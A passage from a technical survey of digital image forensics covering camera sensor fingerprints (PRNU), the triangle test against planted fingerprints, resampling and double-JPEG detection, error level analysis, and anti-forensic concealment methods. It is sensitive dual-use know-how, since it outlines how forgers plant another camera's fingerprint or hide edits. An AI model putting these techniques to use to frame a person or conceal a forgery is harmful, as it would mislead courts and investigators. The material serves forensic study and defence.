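where $Y'$ is the blurred image, $\gamma$ a factor that depends on the ISO setting, $g(Y')$ a factor that depends on local brightness, and $\Phi$ whatever other noise remains, including the last of the PRNU. The base pattern $P$ is the same on many phones. At 12 megapixels, the models from the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 15 share it, and many older ones contain part of it or its mirror image. A fingerprint estimated from portraits is therefore to a large extent Apple's pattern.

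The remedy is to find the blocks that contain $P$ and leave them out, both when estimating the fingerprint and when testing the photograph. An earlier method by Baracchi and colleagues used the phone's depth map, its estimate of how far away each part of the scene is, to choose which areas to leave out. On one photograph from the wrong phone, that method kept almost only artificial noise and gave a score of 1.71 million, on a scale comparable to PCE. Leaving out the blocks containing $P$ gave a score of 4.62.

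Separation was less clean on an iPhone 12 mini and an iPhone 15 with newer software. These phones appear to omit the noise near edges, so the mask keeps blurred areas that contain little PRNU. $P$ is still a useful trace in itself. In a test on 10,079 images, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues used it to recognise 401 of 402 Apple portraits with no false alarms, and it remained detectable after images were sent through WhatsApp.

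*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports peaks along diagonals when fingerprints are correlated with shifted copies of themselves. The versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ sold outside the United States share one such pattern, but the American versions, which have a different processor, lack it. The wide and telephoto cameras of a single S10 share the pattern although each has its own sensor, so it must arise in the processing, but nobody outside Samsung knows which step produces it.

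Raw files bypass that step. A fingerprint made from an S10's raw pictures produced no false matches at a PCE threshold of 60 and matched 94% of that phone's ordinary pictures. The misses were pictures that the phone had merged from several frames. But an analyst needs the phone itself to take raw reference pictures. The cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56 cannot record raw files at all, and their pictures mostly scored above 10,000 whether or not they came from the phone being tested.

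### Subtracting the score of similar phones

Each of these remedies requires someone to work out what a manufacturer's software does, and the software changes. In October 2026 Loison and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no such analysis. A component that all phones of one model share should raise an image's score against every one of their fingerprints by a similar amount. They therefore take the PCE between the image and the candidate phone, and subtract the average PCE between the same image and the other phones with the same model and software version:

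$$\Delta\mathrm{sPCE} = \mathrm{sPCE}(\text{candidate}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{sPCE}(\text{phone } i).$$

The "s" stands for "signed", because a negative correlation gives a negative score. Speaker recognition researchers have long used a similar correction to compare voices.

Suppose that phone A took two pictures and that an analyst compares them with four phones of the same model.

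| | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C | Phone D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1, sPCE | 900 | 700 | 650 | 750 |
| Picture 1, ΔsPCE | 200 | −67 | −133 | 0 |
| Picture 2, sPCE | 300 | 150 | 100 | 110 |
| Picture 2, ΔsPCE | 180 | −20 | −87 | −73 |

No single threshold on the plain score works for both pictures, because phone D scores 750 on the first and phone A scores only 300 on the second. After the subtraction, any threshold between 0 and 180 gives the right answer every time.

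Loison and colleagues tested 30 phones: ten iPhone 17 Pro Max, ten Google Pixel 10 Pro or Pro XL and ten Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. They estimated each phone's fingerprint from 20 pictures and tested it on 20 others, using only pictures with the phone's default processing and no digital zoom. The figures below are the shares of true matches found at a 5% false positive rate.

| Phone and software | sPCE | ΔsPCE |
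|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, three versions | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |

The plain score needed a threshold of 2,652 to reach a 5% false positive rate on the Pixel 10 Pro, 44 times the usual 60. The improvement on the iPhones is good evidence that the sensor's own pattern survives Apple's processing, because subtraction could not reveal a missing signal.

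It is weaker evidence of how well the method would work in an investigation. No group contained more than six phones, and in two groups a 5% false positive rate meant two errors in 40 comparisons. The calculation also assumes that the candidates include the phone that took the picture. A wrong phone then scores low partly because the average subtracted from its score includes the right phone's high score.

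If phone A is left out of the example, phone D's score on the first picture becomes $750 - 675 = 75$. The threshold in the iOS 26.1 test was 59, so phone D would count as a match even though its owner is innocent. Loison and colleagues do not consider the method ready for operational use, and suggest comparing against a fixed set of phones known to be unconnected with the case.

### Suppressing a fingerprint

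A photographer who wants to deny having taken a picture would need to remove the fingerprint. In principle, dividing the picture by $1 + K$ does this, because the sensor multiplied the light by that factor. Smoothing the picture also weakens the pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) includes both operations in a toolkit that forensic laboratories can use to test their own procedures.

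To avoid a match, the photographer has to remove almost all of the pattern. In the four-megapixel example, a true match has a correlation of 0.20, which would have to fall by 98%, to 0.004, to bring the PCE down to 60. Halving the correlation would still leave a PCE of about 40,000. Fridrich and her colleagues regard suppression as difficult because the photographer has only an estimate of $K$, and compression and scene content weaken the real pattern by different amounts in different places.

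The margin is much smaller for reduced copies. The textured Canon photograph in the previous section scored 58 against a threshold of 53.5 after ordinary shrinking and strong compression, with no attempt to hide anything. The analyst's best response is to obtain the largest available version of the file. The analyst can also estimate how strong the fingerprint should be in bright, smooth areas. If someone presents a file as straight from a camera and the pattern is missing where it should be plain, the file has probably been processed further, though that alone does not establish a motive.

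### Planting a fingerprint in someone else's picture

Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan already recognised in their first work on PRNU that someone could copy a fingerprint from one camera's pictures to another's. Fridrich describes the attack as a story about two people. Alice posts photographs online. Eve wants to frame her, so she estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera from $N$ of those photographs and adds it to a picture $J$ that a different camera took:

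$$J' = J\,(1 + \alpha \hat{K}_E).$$

Here $\hat{K}_E$ is Eve's estimate and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The formula models what a sensor does to light, so the usual detector responds to $J'$ as it would to a picture from Alice's camera. Eve does not have to remove the pattern of the camera that really took the picture, because it is too weak to notice unless the examiner has that camera or other pictures from it.

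Other traces can still expose her. If the two cameras are of different models, the demosaicing traces and JPEG step sizes in $J'$ may not match Alice's camera. A fingerprint is also suspicious if it is too strong or appears in an overexposed sky, where a real sensor leaves none. Fridrich set these traces aside and asked whether anything else in the picture would expose a forger who used a camera of the same model and guessed the right strength.

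### The triangle test

Eve's forgery can be detected because she cannot estimate the fingerprint without also copying some of the random noise in Alice's photographs. Averaging weakens this noise but never removes it. If Eve used 20 pictures, her estimate contains each picture's entire residual at about a twentieth of its strength, including noise unique to that exposure. Two pictures that Alice really took share the PRNU but not this exposure-specific noise.

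Alice can look for the surplus with what Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, call the triangle test. She first makes a fresh fingerprint $\hat{K}_A$ from new pictures that Eve cannot have had. Then she takes one of her old photographs, $I$, and measures how strongly its residual $W_I$ and the residual $W_{J'}$ of the suspect picture each correlate with $\hat{K}_A$. From these two values she predicts how strongly the residuals should correlate with each other if they share only the fingerprint:

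$$\hat{c} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(W_I, \hat{K}_A)\;\mathrm{corr}(W_{J'}, \hat{K}_A)\;\mu}{q^2}.$$

The factor $q$ is the correlation between $\hat{K}_A$ and the true pattern, and $\mu$ corrects for whether the two pictures are bright in the same places. The three correlations form the sides of the triangle. If the measured correlation between $W_I$ and $W_{J'}$ is well above $\hat{c}$, Eve probably used $I$.

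In the running example, two pictures from the same camera should correlate at about 0.05. A residual's noise has 18 times the variance of its PRNU, so if Eve used the picture, this correlation is multiplied by about $1 + 18/N$. It nearly doubles with 20 pictures but rises by only 9% with 200. Real predictions are often off by that much, because scenes differ in ways that $\mu$ does not capture.

Alice therefore has to learn how far off the prediction usually is. Fridrich measured the errors on 358 photographs not used in the forgery and set the threshold from their spread. The table gives the share of Eve's source photographs that the test then identified, as a range over six forged pictures.

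| Photographs Eve used | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found, false positive rate $10^{-3}$ | 95–100% | 64–94% | 21–63% | 3–15% |
| Found, false positive rate $10^{-4}$ | 95–100% | 42–90% | 8–44% | 0–6% |

Alice does not need a very accurate estimate of her own camera's fingerprint, since one made from fifteen pictures of blue sky worked as well as one made from seventy. The content of the forged picture mattered more. Detection rates were low for a picture in which overexposed sky filled about a quarter of the frame, and lowest for a smooth picture that needed only a faint planted fingerprint.

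The rates in the right-hand column are low, but they apply to one photograph at a time. If Alice still has all 200 photographs that Eve used and tests each one, she should find between 6 and 30 of them, compared with 0.2 by chance alone. Goljan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a pooled test, which checks whether the deviations from the prediction are too large as a group. For each photograph, Alice works out how probable its deviation would be if Eve had not used it. She then averages the logarithms of these probabilities, and an unusually low average points to a forgery.

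In one trial Eve used 100 photographs and Alice picked 40 candidates at random, about half of which Eve had used. At a false positive rate of $10^{-3}$, the single test found 48% of the source photographs, and the pooled test detected the forgery 99% of the time. At $10^{-4}$ the figures were 11% and 82%. According to Fridrich, pooling still works when Eve has more than 300 photographs. It gets weaker as Alice adds candidates Eve hadn't used, since they dilute the average.

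Even if Alice has lost the photographs that Eve used, she can apply the test to two of Eve's forgeries, because both contain the same fingerprint estimate with the same errors. Goljan and colleagues compared such forgeries with each other and detected 82–99% of them when Eve had used 20 photographs and 40–85% when she had used 100, at a false positive rate of $10^{-3}$.

Fridrich notes that Eve can weaken the test somewhat by limiting extreme values in the residuals before averaging them, since these values contribute much of the surplus. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2017) targets both the camera match and the triangle test.

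### A new check on simulated cameras

In November 2026 Geradts, who works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, published a version of the triangle test for examiners. It compares the questioned picture $Y$ with every pair of photographs in the pool that a forger might have used, and takes the highest product of three correlations:

$$T = \max_{i<j}\; r_{Yi}\, r_{Yj}\, r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the residuals of photographs $i$ and $j$, and $r_{Yi}$ the correlation between the residuals of $Y$ and photograph $i$.

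To judge whether $T$ is high, the examiner also calculates it for a reference group of unrelated pictures. The score $z$ is the distance between $T$ and the group's median, divided by a measure of the group's spread.

Geradts ran 100 trials on simulated sensors of 128 by 128 pixels. In each, the forger estimated a fingerprint from 10 pictures and planted it in a picture from another camera, just strongly enough to reach a PCE of 60. The change was invisible, typically 0.28 of a grey level. The triangle test separated the forgeries from innocent pictures with an AUC of 0.999, and caught all the forgeries at a false positive rate of 5%.

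If $z$ followed a normal distribution, about one innocent picture in 740 would exceed a threshold of 3. In the simulation 13 in 100 did, and one of them scored 16.1, well above the lowest-scoring forgery at 8.8. Geradts concludes that examiners must set the threshold from comparable pictures, and that his own thresholds do not carry over to real cases. Real pictures contain compression and demosaicing traces that the simulation leaves out.

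Two features of the simulation's design probably make the result look better than it would in a real dispute. The pool held only 10 photographs, which makes forgery easier to detect, since detection fell quickly in Fridrich's tests as the forger gathered more. The innocent pictures also all came from the other camera, so they did not contain the target's fingerprint. In court, the alternative to a forgery is a genuine picture from the accused person's camera, which shares its PRNU with the whole pool and so also raises $T$. The test of Goljan and colleagues allows for this by predicting the correlation that a shared fingerprint should produce, but the simulation did not measure whether $T$ separates forgeries from genuine pictures.

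### What a match is worth in court

Forensic examiners routinely use PRNU. Iuliani and colleagues list two programs that police forces use, PRNU Compare Professional from the Netherlands Forensic Institute and Amped Authenticate, and cite *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 federal case in Alabama, as an example of PRNU evidence in court.

The value of a match depends on how much likelier it is if the suspect's camera took the photograph than if another camera did. In the 2009 Flickr test, 97.6% of comparisons with the right camera and 0.0024% of those with a wrong one passed the threshold, so a match was about 40,000 times likelier with the right camera. Iuliani and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 18.1% between Galaxy S10 phones for 12-megapixel pictures, so a match could be at most 5.5 times likelier with the right phone. For the Fujifilm X-T30 the ratio would be about 1, and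 a match would be useless for telling two of them apart. An expert who quotes the 2009 error rate for a recent phone can overstate the evidence by a factor of thousands.

A good forensic report would give the error rate for the same phone model, software version and shooting mode, and would mention any sign of portrait mode or Adobe software. An examiner without that error rate can at least compare the photograph with the fingerprints of several other phones of the same model.

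A very high PCE does not rule out forgery, because a forger can choose how strong to make the planted fingerprint. The risk of forgery matters most when the accused has posted many original files online. If the triangle test points to particular posted photographs as the source of the fingerprint, that strongly supports the accused. A negative result clears the photograph of suspicion only if the forger could have had few pictures to work with. Geradts adds that a wrong finding of forgery does as much harm as a missed one, and treats the test as evidence to weigh alongside the file's history.

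### Networks that learn to imitate camera traces

The triangle test relies on the forger averaging residuals and adding the result to a picture, but a neural network can learn to produce a camera's traces without that step. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, to insert the traces of a chosen camera model into computer-generated pictures. The altered pictures fooled both programs that identify camera models and synthetic image detectors, although the network had not seen any of these detectors in training. It needed only sample pictures from the target camera.

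SpoC imitates a camera model, so it would not by itself link a picture to a particular person's phone. Geradts cites a 2025 paper, *Spoofing Camera Source Attribution via PRNU Transfer Attacks on Physical and AI-Generated Images*, that extends fingerprint transfer to camera pictures and generated ones. A generated picture has no sensor fingerprint for a forger to hide, but *Boon or Bane* (2026) notes that generators leave characteristic noise patterns of their own. The paper examines whether this noise interferes with that of modern phones.

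Learned transfer weakens the triangle test because the noise of any single source photograph need not reappear in the forgery. Even if Alice had every picture Eve used, she might find no surplus correlation between the forgery and any of them. A second neural network might learn to detect such forgeries, but it would be hard to explain to a judge why it had flagged a picture, whereas the triangle test can identify the photographs the forger used. Geradts considers finding an equally explainable test for learned transfer the main open problem.

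## Traces of resizing, recompression and copying, and how forgers hide them

An analyst with only a single file, and no camera to compare it with, can still look for traces of editing. Resizing, recompressing and duplicating all leave regular patterns in the pixel values. Researchers devised most of the classic tests for these patterns between about 2003 and 2012. They often used uncompressed or lightly compressed pictures, so the reported detection rates are for easier material than the copies that circulate online.

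### Interpolated pixels

A forger who combines two people in one picture often has to enlarge one of them to match the other. Software does this by interpolation, calculating new pixels from the old ones nearby. Rotating and stretching work the same way, and all of these operations are called resampling. For example, doubling the resolution of a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 40 by linear interpolation inserts the midpoints, giving 10, 15, 20, 30, 40.

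A slightly longer row, made from the values 10, 20, 40, 36 and 60, shows the trace. The table compares each pixel with the average of its two neighbours.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Average of neighbours | – | 15 | 22.5 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 43 | 48 | – |
| Difference | – | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −7 | 0 | – |

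Every second difference is zero, which would hardly ever happen in a row straight from a camera.

An analyst does not know beforehand which pixels a program interpolated or what weights it used, but knowing either would make the other easy to find. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, estimated both at once with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts from a guess at the weights, predicts each pixel from its neighbours, and gives each pixel a probability of being interpolated, which is high where the prediction error is small. It then refits the weights by least squares, counting each pixel in proportion to its probability, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The probabilities form a map of the image, and if they rise and fall periodically, the map's Fourier transform shows isolated peaks.

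Other scales produce longer periods. Enlarging a picture to 105% turns every 20 pixels into 21, so the interpolation weights repeat every 21 pixels. A row of 2,100 pixels contains a hundred repetitions, which the detector can add up to find the pattern beneath noise and scene content. Shrinking leaves a weaker trace because neighbouring new pixels share fewer of the old ones. *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018) describes detecting shrinking as less robust than detecting enlargement.

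Popescu and Farid demonstrated their method on uncompressed TIFF files and on JPEG and GIF files with minimal compression. Stronger JPEG compression interferes with their detector by adding its own pattern, which repeats every eight pixels. A later method measures how much the second difference of the pixel values (the last row of the table multiplied by −2) varies. According to *Boosting Image Forgery Detection*, it can detect enlargement even at very low JPEG quality. But Peng, Wu and Kang (2017) say in *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* that detectors of periodic patterns become significantly less accurate once the resampled picture is compressed. The type of resizing probably explains much of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues found that trained classifiers did better on pictures that were enlarged and then compressed, but that shrinking followed by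 compression remained difficult to detect.

Social media platforms commonly create this difficult case by shrinking uploaded pictures and then compressing them. The resizing interpolates every pixel, even in an unmanipulated photograph, so signs of resampling are suspicious only in a region whose pattern differs from its surroundings. The platform's resizing also weakens that difference.

### Irregular sampling

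A detector that adds up repetitions fails if the repetitions do not line up. To cause this, Kirchner and Böhme (2008), in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, shifted the point where the program calculates each new pixel by a small random amount. Between pixels with values 20 and 40, for example, the program might take a point 55% of the way along instead of halfway, and produce 31 instead of 30. No single set of weights then fits all the interpolated pixels. The method also applies a median filter to part of the image, which breaks up the remaining regularity, and reduces the random shifts near sharp edges, where they would cause visible jitter.

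In tests on up to 200 images, with a false positive rate of 1%, detectors found ordinary enlargement, rotation and moderate shrinking very reliably, but found only 10–20% of the pictures in which the forger had concealed these changes. The concealed pictures differed from ordinarily rotated ones by about 2.6 grey levels and from ordinarily scaled ones by between 2.6 and 8 levels, calculated from Böhme and Kirchner's figures. An analyst cannot measure this loss of quality without the forger's ordinary version.

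Random shifts disturb the periodic pattern left by resizing, but the forger still has to interpolate, and interpolation smooths noise. If two neighbouring pixels have independent noise of the same strength, their average has half the noise variance. A shift that changes the weights to 55% and 45% barely alters this, since $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$. The picture therefore still lacks fine detail.

Peng and colleagues based a detector on this shortage. It keeps only the finest detail in several directions, fits a model that predicts each filtered value from its neighbours, and gives the model's coefficients to a classifier. The same classifier recognises ordinary and concealed resampling, so the analyst need not know which to expect. Peng and colleagues also credit an earlier detector with excellent results against the concealment. It used statistics from steganalysis, the detection of hidden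 messages in images.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounds of Resampling Forensics*, Pasquini and Böhme (2017) calculated the statistical distance between a signal and its shrunken version, and found evidence of traces other than periodicity. A forger who removes the periodic pattern could therefore still be caught by a detector that looks for other traces. *Robust Resampling Detection in Digital Images* presents further attacks on resampling detectors and a detector that withstands some of them.

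### Saving a JPEG twice

Anyone who edits a JPEG photograph has to open it, change it and save it again, so most of the picture is compressed twice. JPEG divides each frequency coefficient by a step size and stores the rounded result. If the second save uses a different step size from the first, the two roundings interact.

Suppose the first save used a step of 3 and the second a step of 2, with halves rounded up. After the first save, every coefficient is a multiple of 3.

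| Coefficient after first save | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Value stored by second save | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

When a picture is saved with a step of 3 and then with a step of 2, the stored values 1, 4, 7 and every third value after that never occur. All of them would be common in a picture saved only once with a step of 2. If the steps come in the opposite order, there are no gaps, but each odd stored value collects two multiples of 2 from the first save and each even one collects a single multiple, so a histogram of the coefficients alternates between tall and short bars. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) explains in its review of earlier methods that an analyst can also use the spacing of such gaps and peaks to estimate the step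 sizes of the first save.

Some pairs of steps leave no pattern. If the two steps are equal, the second save changes almost nothing, and if the second is a whole multiple of the first, the same number of old values map to each new one. The pattern also fades when the second compression is much stronger. With a first step of 3 and a second of 20, six or seven old values map to each new one, so the pattern is faint.

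Researchers have worked on these gaps since. *Forensics of High Quality and Nearly Identical JPEG Image Recompression* (Pasquini, Schöttle and colleagues, 2016) focuses on quality settings of 90 and above and on repeated saves at the same or nearly the same quality. *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) uses a different trace to detect repeated saves with identical quantization steps. Decompression rounds pixels to whole numbers, which pushes a few coefficients over a rounding boundary each time, but fewer coefficients change as the saves continue. The untouched parts of a doctored photograph have been through more saves than the altered part, so they change less when the image is saved again.

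Double compression on its own shows only that someone saved the file twice. Farid mentions that a person can do this by accident after merely viewing a picture.

### Finding the part with a different history

Local differences are more informative. Suppose a forger opens a JPEG photograph, inserts newly made content and saves the result as a JPEG. As *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) explains, the altered blocks have then been compressed once and the untouched blocks twice. The gaps in the histogram therefore indicate untouched material, and the analyst looks for blocks with values that fall in those gaps.

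*Image Forgery Localization via Block-Grained Analysis of JPEG Artifacts* (Bianchi and Piva, 2012) turned this into a probability for every block of eight by eight pixels. In the example with steps of 3 and 2, a stored 2 in an untouched block comes from an original coefficient between 1.5 and 4.5, a range of 3. In a block saved once, it comes from a coefficient between 3 and 5, a range of 2. If the original values are spread evenly, a stored 2 is therefore 1.5 times as likely in an untouched block as in one saved once, and so is a stored 3, 5 or 6. A stored 1 or 4 should be impossible in an untouched block.

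A single coefficient is therefore weak evidence, but ten that all avoid the gaps make two compressions $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times as likely as one. In practice, rounding pixels between saves moves a few coefficients of untouched blocks into the gaps, and Bianchi and Piva's model allows for this. The model does not work for stored zeros at most frequencies, so a patch of clear sky, where nearly all coefficients are zero, provides very little evidence either way.

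A region pasted from another JPEG keeps traces of its older block grid, which seldom lines up with the new one. To find the old grid, the analyst recalculates the frequency coefficients on shifted grids. On the right grid, they cluster around multiples of the old quantization step. The final save blurs these clusters by about $Q_2/\sqrt{12}$, where $Q_2$ is its quantization step. If the old step is 10, a final step of 6 gives a blur of 1.7 and the clusters remain distinct, but a final step of 20 gives a blur of 5.8 and they run together.

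According to *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), some earlier methods needed regions of about 256 by 256 pixels and lost much of their accuracy on smaller ones. Bianchi and Piva point out that the developers of two other earlier methods had tested them only with a second quality setting of 75 or 80. Neural networks have since taken over much of this work, often using the same histograms as input.

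Sharing a doctored photograph online can erase this evidence completely. When a platform resizes the photograph, it mixes pixels from different blocks, so the coefficients no longer fall on multiples of the old quantization steps. Saving the resized photograph then gives all of it, including the forged region, the same new grid. If the platform recompresses the photograph without resizing it, the old steps can still be detectable, provided the new compression is not too strong.

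### Error level analysis

Error level analysis is the most popular test of this kind and one of the least reliable. The user saves the suspect picture again as a JPEG at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one and brightens the difference. A pasted region with a different compression history should change by a different amount and so stand out. Neal Krawetz, who writes the Hacker Factor blog, named the method in 2007. The method needs no reference camera or statistics, and the FotoForensics website will run it on any uploaded picture.

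The amount of change also depends on what the picture shows. Suppose an untouched photograph was saved with a step of 7 and the test saves it again with a step of 10. In a smooth sky the coefficients are 0 and stay 0. In a tree they might be 28, 35 and 49, which become 30, 40 and 50. The tree therefore looks bright on the map although nobody has edited it. If a forger covers a bird with another patch of smooth sky, the patch is as dark on the map as the sky around it. Untrained readers tend to look for bright areas, which are often just edges, lettering and foliage.

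The map also has no threshold. Each reader decides how bright is too bright, so nobody can quote a false positive rate. After enough saves, the coefficients stop changing and the map goes dark everywhere, including over any forgery.

Two public disputes show how error level analysis goes wrong. In May 2013 Krawetz used it on the 2012 World Press Photo of the Year and concluded that the photo was a composite. Independent experts examined the photographer's files for the organisers and confirmed that the picture was genuine. One of them, Hany Farid, said the method is equally likely to label altered images as original and original images as altered. In 2015 the investigative group Bellingcat relied on the method when it accused the Russian defence ministry of editing satellite images related to the downing of Flight MH17. The forensic specialist Jens Kriese dismissed error level analysis as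 a hobbyists' method, and Krawetz himself said that Bellingcat had misinterpreted the results.

Farid's own method, JPEG ghosts, uses the same idea more carefully. The analyst resaves the picture at a series of JPEG qualities. At the setting that matches the pasted region's earlier compression, that region changes least and appears as a dark patch. Bianchi and Piva note that this works only if the pasted region had a lower quality than the rest of the picture.

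### Hiding compression with noise

A forger may want to deny that a picture was ever a JPEG, for example to present it as a camera's raw original. In a decompressed JPEG, the frequency coefficients cluster at multiples of the step size, leaving gaps in between. In a picture that has never been compressed, their distribution is a smooth curve that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides.

Stamm's 2012 University of Maryland dissertation, *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics*, describes how to restore the curve. The method estimates the curve's shape from the compressed coefficients, then adds noise that spreads each cluster over the range of values it came from. With a step of 10, the cluster at 40 spreads over the values from 35 to 45. In one example, saved at JPEG quality 65, the result differed from the compressed picture by about two grey levels.

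Stamm tested this on 1,338 images, each compressed at qualities 90, 70 and 50. A standard detector, which estimates the step sizes of any previous compression, classified all 4,014 treated images as never compressed. In an earlier test on 244 images, the detector still recognised previous compression in 4% of the images at quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner object that the earlier publication gave no false positive rate, so some of those detections may have been due to chance.

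The same trick can hide double compression. Stamm saved a picture at quality 75, added the noise and saved it again at quality 85, and the histogram resembled that of a picture saved only once. The noise does not remove the faint lines at the block boundaries, so he filtered the pixels and added a little more noise. This hid even fairly strong compression from one detector of block edges, but failed at quality 10. Böhme and Kirchner warn that a detector that measures block edges differently might still succeed.

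Noise also hides the gaps and spikes that a change of brightness or contrast leaves in an image's histogram of grey levels. In one test, a detector caught every such change at a false positive rate of 10%, set on 693 natural images. After a forger's program added noise around the affected levels, the detector caught none of the altered images at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Detecting the noise

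Stamm's method repaired the histogram by adding noise, which left a trace in the pixels. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics*, resaved suspect images at a range of qualities and measured how noisy each result was. For example, if the original save used a step of 10 and left two coefficients at 40, the added noise might move them to 37 and 43. Resaving with a step of 10 returns both to 40 and removes the noise, while a step of 6 produces 36 and 42, so the noise remains. A treated picture therefore becomes noticeably smoother when resaved at its original quality. The method detected 97% of the forgeries in a large set of images and could also identify the quality the forger had tried to hide.

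*Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013), by the same three researchers, extended the method to arbitrary tables of step sizes. The extended method's accuracy averaged 93%, or above 99% excluding nearly lossless compression, where the steps are so small that the forger has to add hardly any noise.

Another weakness of Stamm's method was its estimate of the curve. Strong compression can round every coefficient at a given frequency to zero, which leaves no data for estimating how quickly the curve falls. A detector aimed at these frequencies caught images treated with the method. An improved version filled in the missing estimates and escaped that detector, but another detector caught it using calibration, a steganalysis technique that compares an image with a slightly shifted copy of itself. Researchers had reached this point by 2011, in experiments on two sets of 800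 greyscale images.

Forgery methods caught up again with *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (2014), in which Valenzise and colleagues attacked detectors of the kind they had built themselves. They added a denoising step after the noise, which removes the grain from the pixels but leaves the coefficients spread out. When the denoiser was designed for JPEG pictures, the published detectors did no better than chance. The attack reduced image quality somewhat, but automatic tools that rate quality without the original could not use the loss to expose the attack. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* reports similar success, with reasonable loss of quality, against detectors of both compression and concealment.

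Later detectors measure relations between pixels instead of counting single values. Singh and Singh (2019) use co-occurrence matrices, which record how often each pair of values appears side by side. Two pictures with identical histograms can have very different pair counts, so repairing the histogram does not repair the pair counts. Barni, Stamm and Tondi, in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, report that such pair statistics have also detected hidden contrast changes and hidden double compression, but warn that designing attacks and detectors against each other can become a never-ending loop. The 97% and 93% above are therefore rates against one generation of concealment methods, and an analyst should not apply them to a picture from a forger who knows later ones.

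### Colour-filter traces

The camera's colour mosaic produces a trace much like that of resizing, because demosaicing interpolates colour values in a regular pattern. The expectation-maximisation algorithm can therefore find these interpolated values too. The Fourier transform of an untouched picture shows peaks at predictable places, and a region without them may have come from elsewhere or been heavily edited.

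Here the forger has to add a trace. A crude method discards the values that a camera would not have measured and interpolates them again. Kirchner and Böhme developed a gentler method, which looks for the smallest change that makes the picture fit the mosaic pattern. In a test on 1,000 images, a detector perfectly separated the originals from manipulated versions. After Kirchner and Böhme added the artificial pattern, every manipulated picture passed as an original.

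Many of the artificial patterns, however, scored higher than those of genuine photographs, because a real camera processes and compresses the picture after interpolating the colours, which weakens the trace. Böhme and Kirchner therefore suggest that an unusually perfect pattern could arouse suspicion, and that a forger might respond by blending the artificial version with the manipulated one.

The colour-filter pattern does not last long outside the camera. It depends on differences between immediate neighbours, which are the finest detail in the picture and the first thing JPEG compression discards. Shrinking the picture also disrupts the pattern, because each new pixel mixes measured and interpolated values. It is therefore normal for a photograph from social media to lack the pattern.

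### Copied regions

Copy-move forgery leaves two nearly identical regions in one picture. Finding them by comparing every block of pixels with every other takes too long, because a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 986,049 overlapping blocks of eight by eight pixels, which form almost 490 billion pairs.

Farid describes two methods that avoid this by sorting. Both reduce each block to a few numbers, using either JPEG's frequency transform or principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of pixels that vary most. They then sort the blocks by these numbers, which puts similar blocks next to each other, and record the displacement between the blocks in each adjacent pair. If someone copied a region of 60 by 40 pixels to a place 200 pixels to the right, 1,749 pairs of blocks have the same displacement, while pairs that are similar by chance have displacements in all directions.

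Copy-detection methods tolerate some noise and compression because they keep only a coarse description of each block. They should therefore work better on images shared online than the other tests in this section, since a platform processes the original region and its copy in much the same way and the methods compare visible content. But if the picture has been shrunk heavily, a small copied region may contain too few blocks for the copy to be detected.

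The test can also flag untouched regions that look alike, such as patches of clear sky or identical windows in a row. A correct match does not show which of the two regions is the copy, though a misaligned JPEG grid in one of them may. Rotating or resizing the copy disrupts the block comparison, but the interpolation this requires can leave a resampling trace in that region alone.

Other detectors match keypoints, distinctive spots such as corners that software can recognise after rotation and scaling. Forgers can remove the keypoints from the copied area and insert false ones elsewhere. Barni and colleagues cite both this attack and a detector that exposes it.

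## Neural networks trained to read noise residuals

Each test described so far looks for one trace that a researcher identified beforehand, such as a gap in a histogram or a repeated displacement. A neural network can instead learn from thousands of example pictures which regularities matter, and a single network can respond to noise, demosaicing and compression traces together. However, forgers can use the same calculation that trains a network to work out how to change a picture so that the network gives a wrong result.

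### From fixed filters to learned ones

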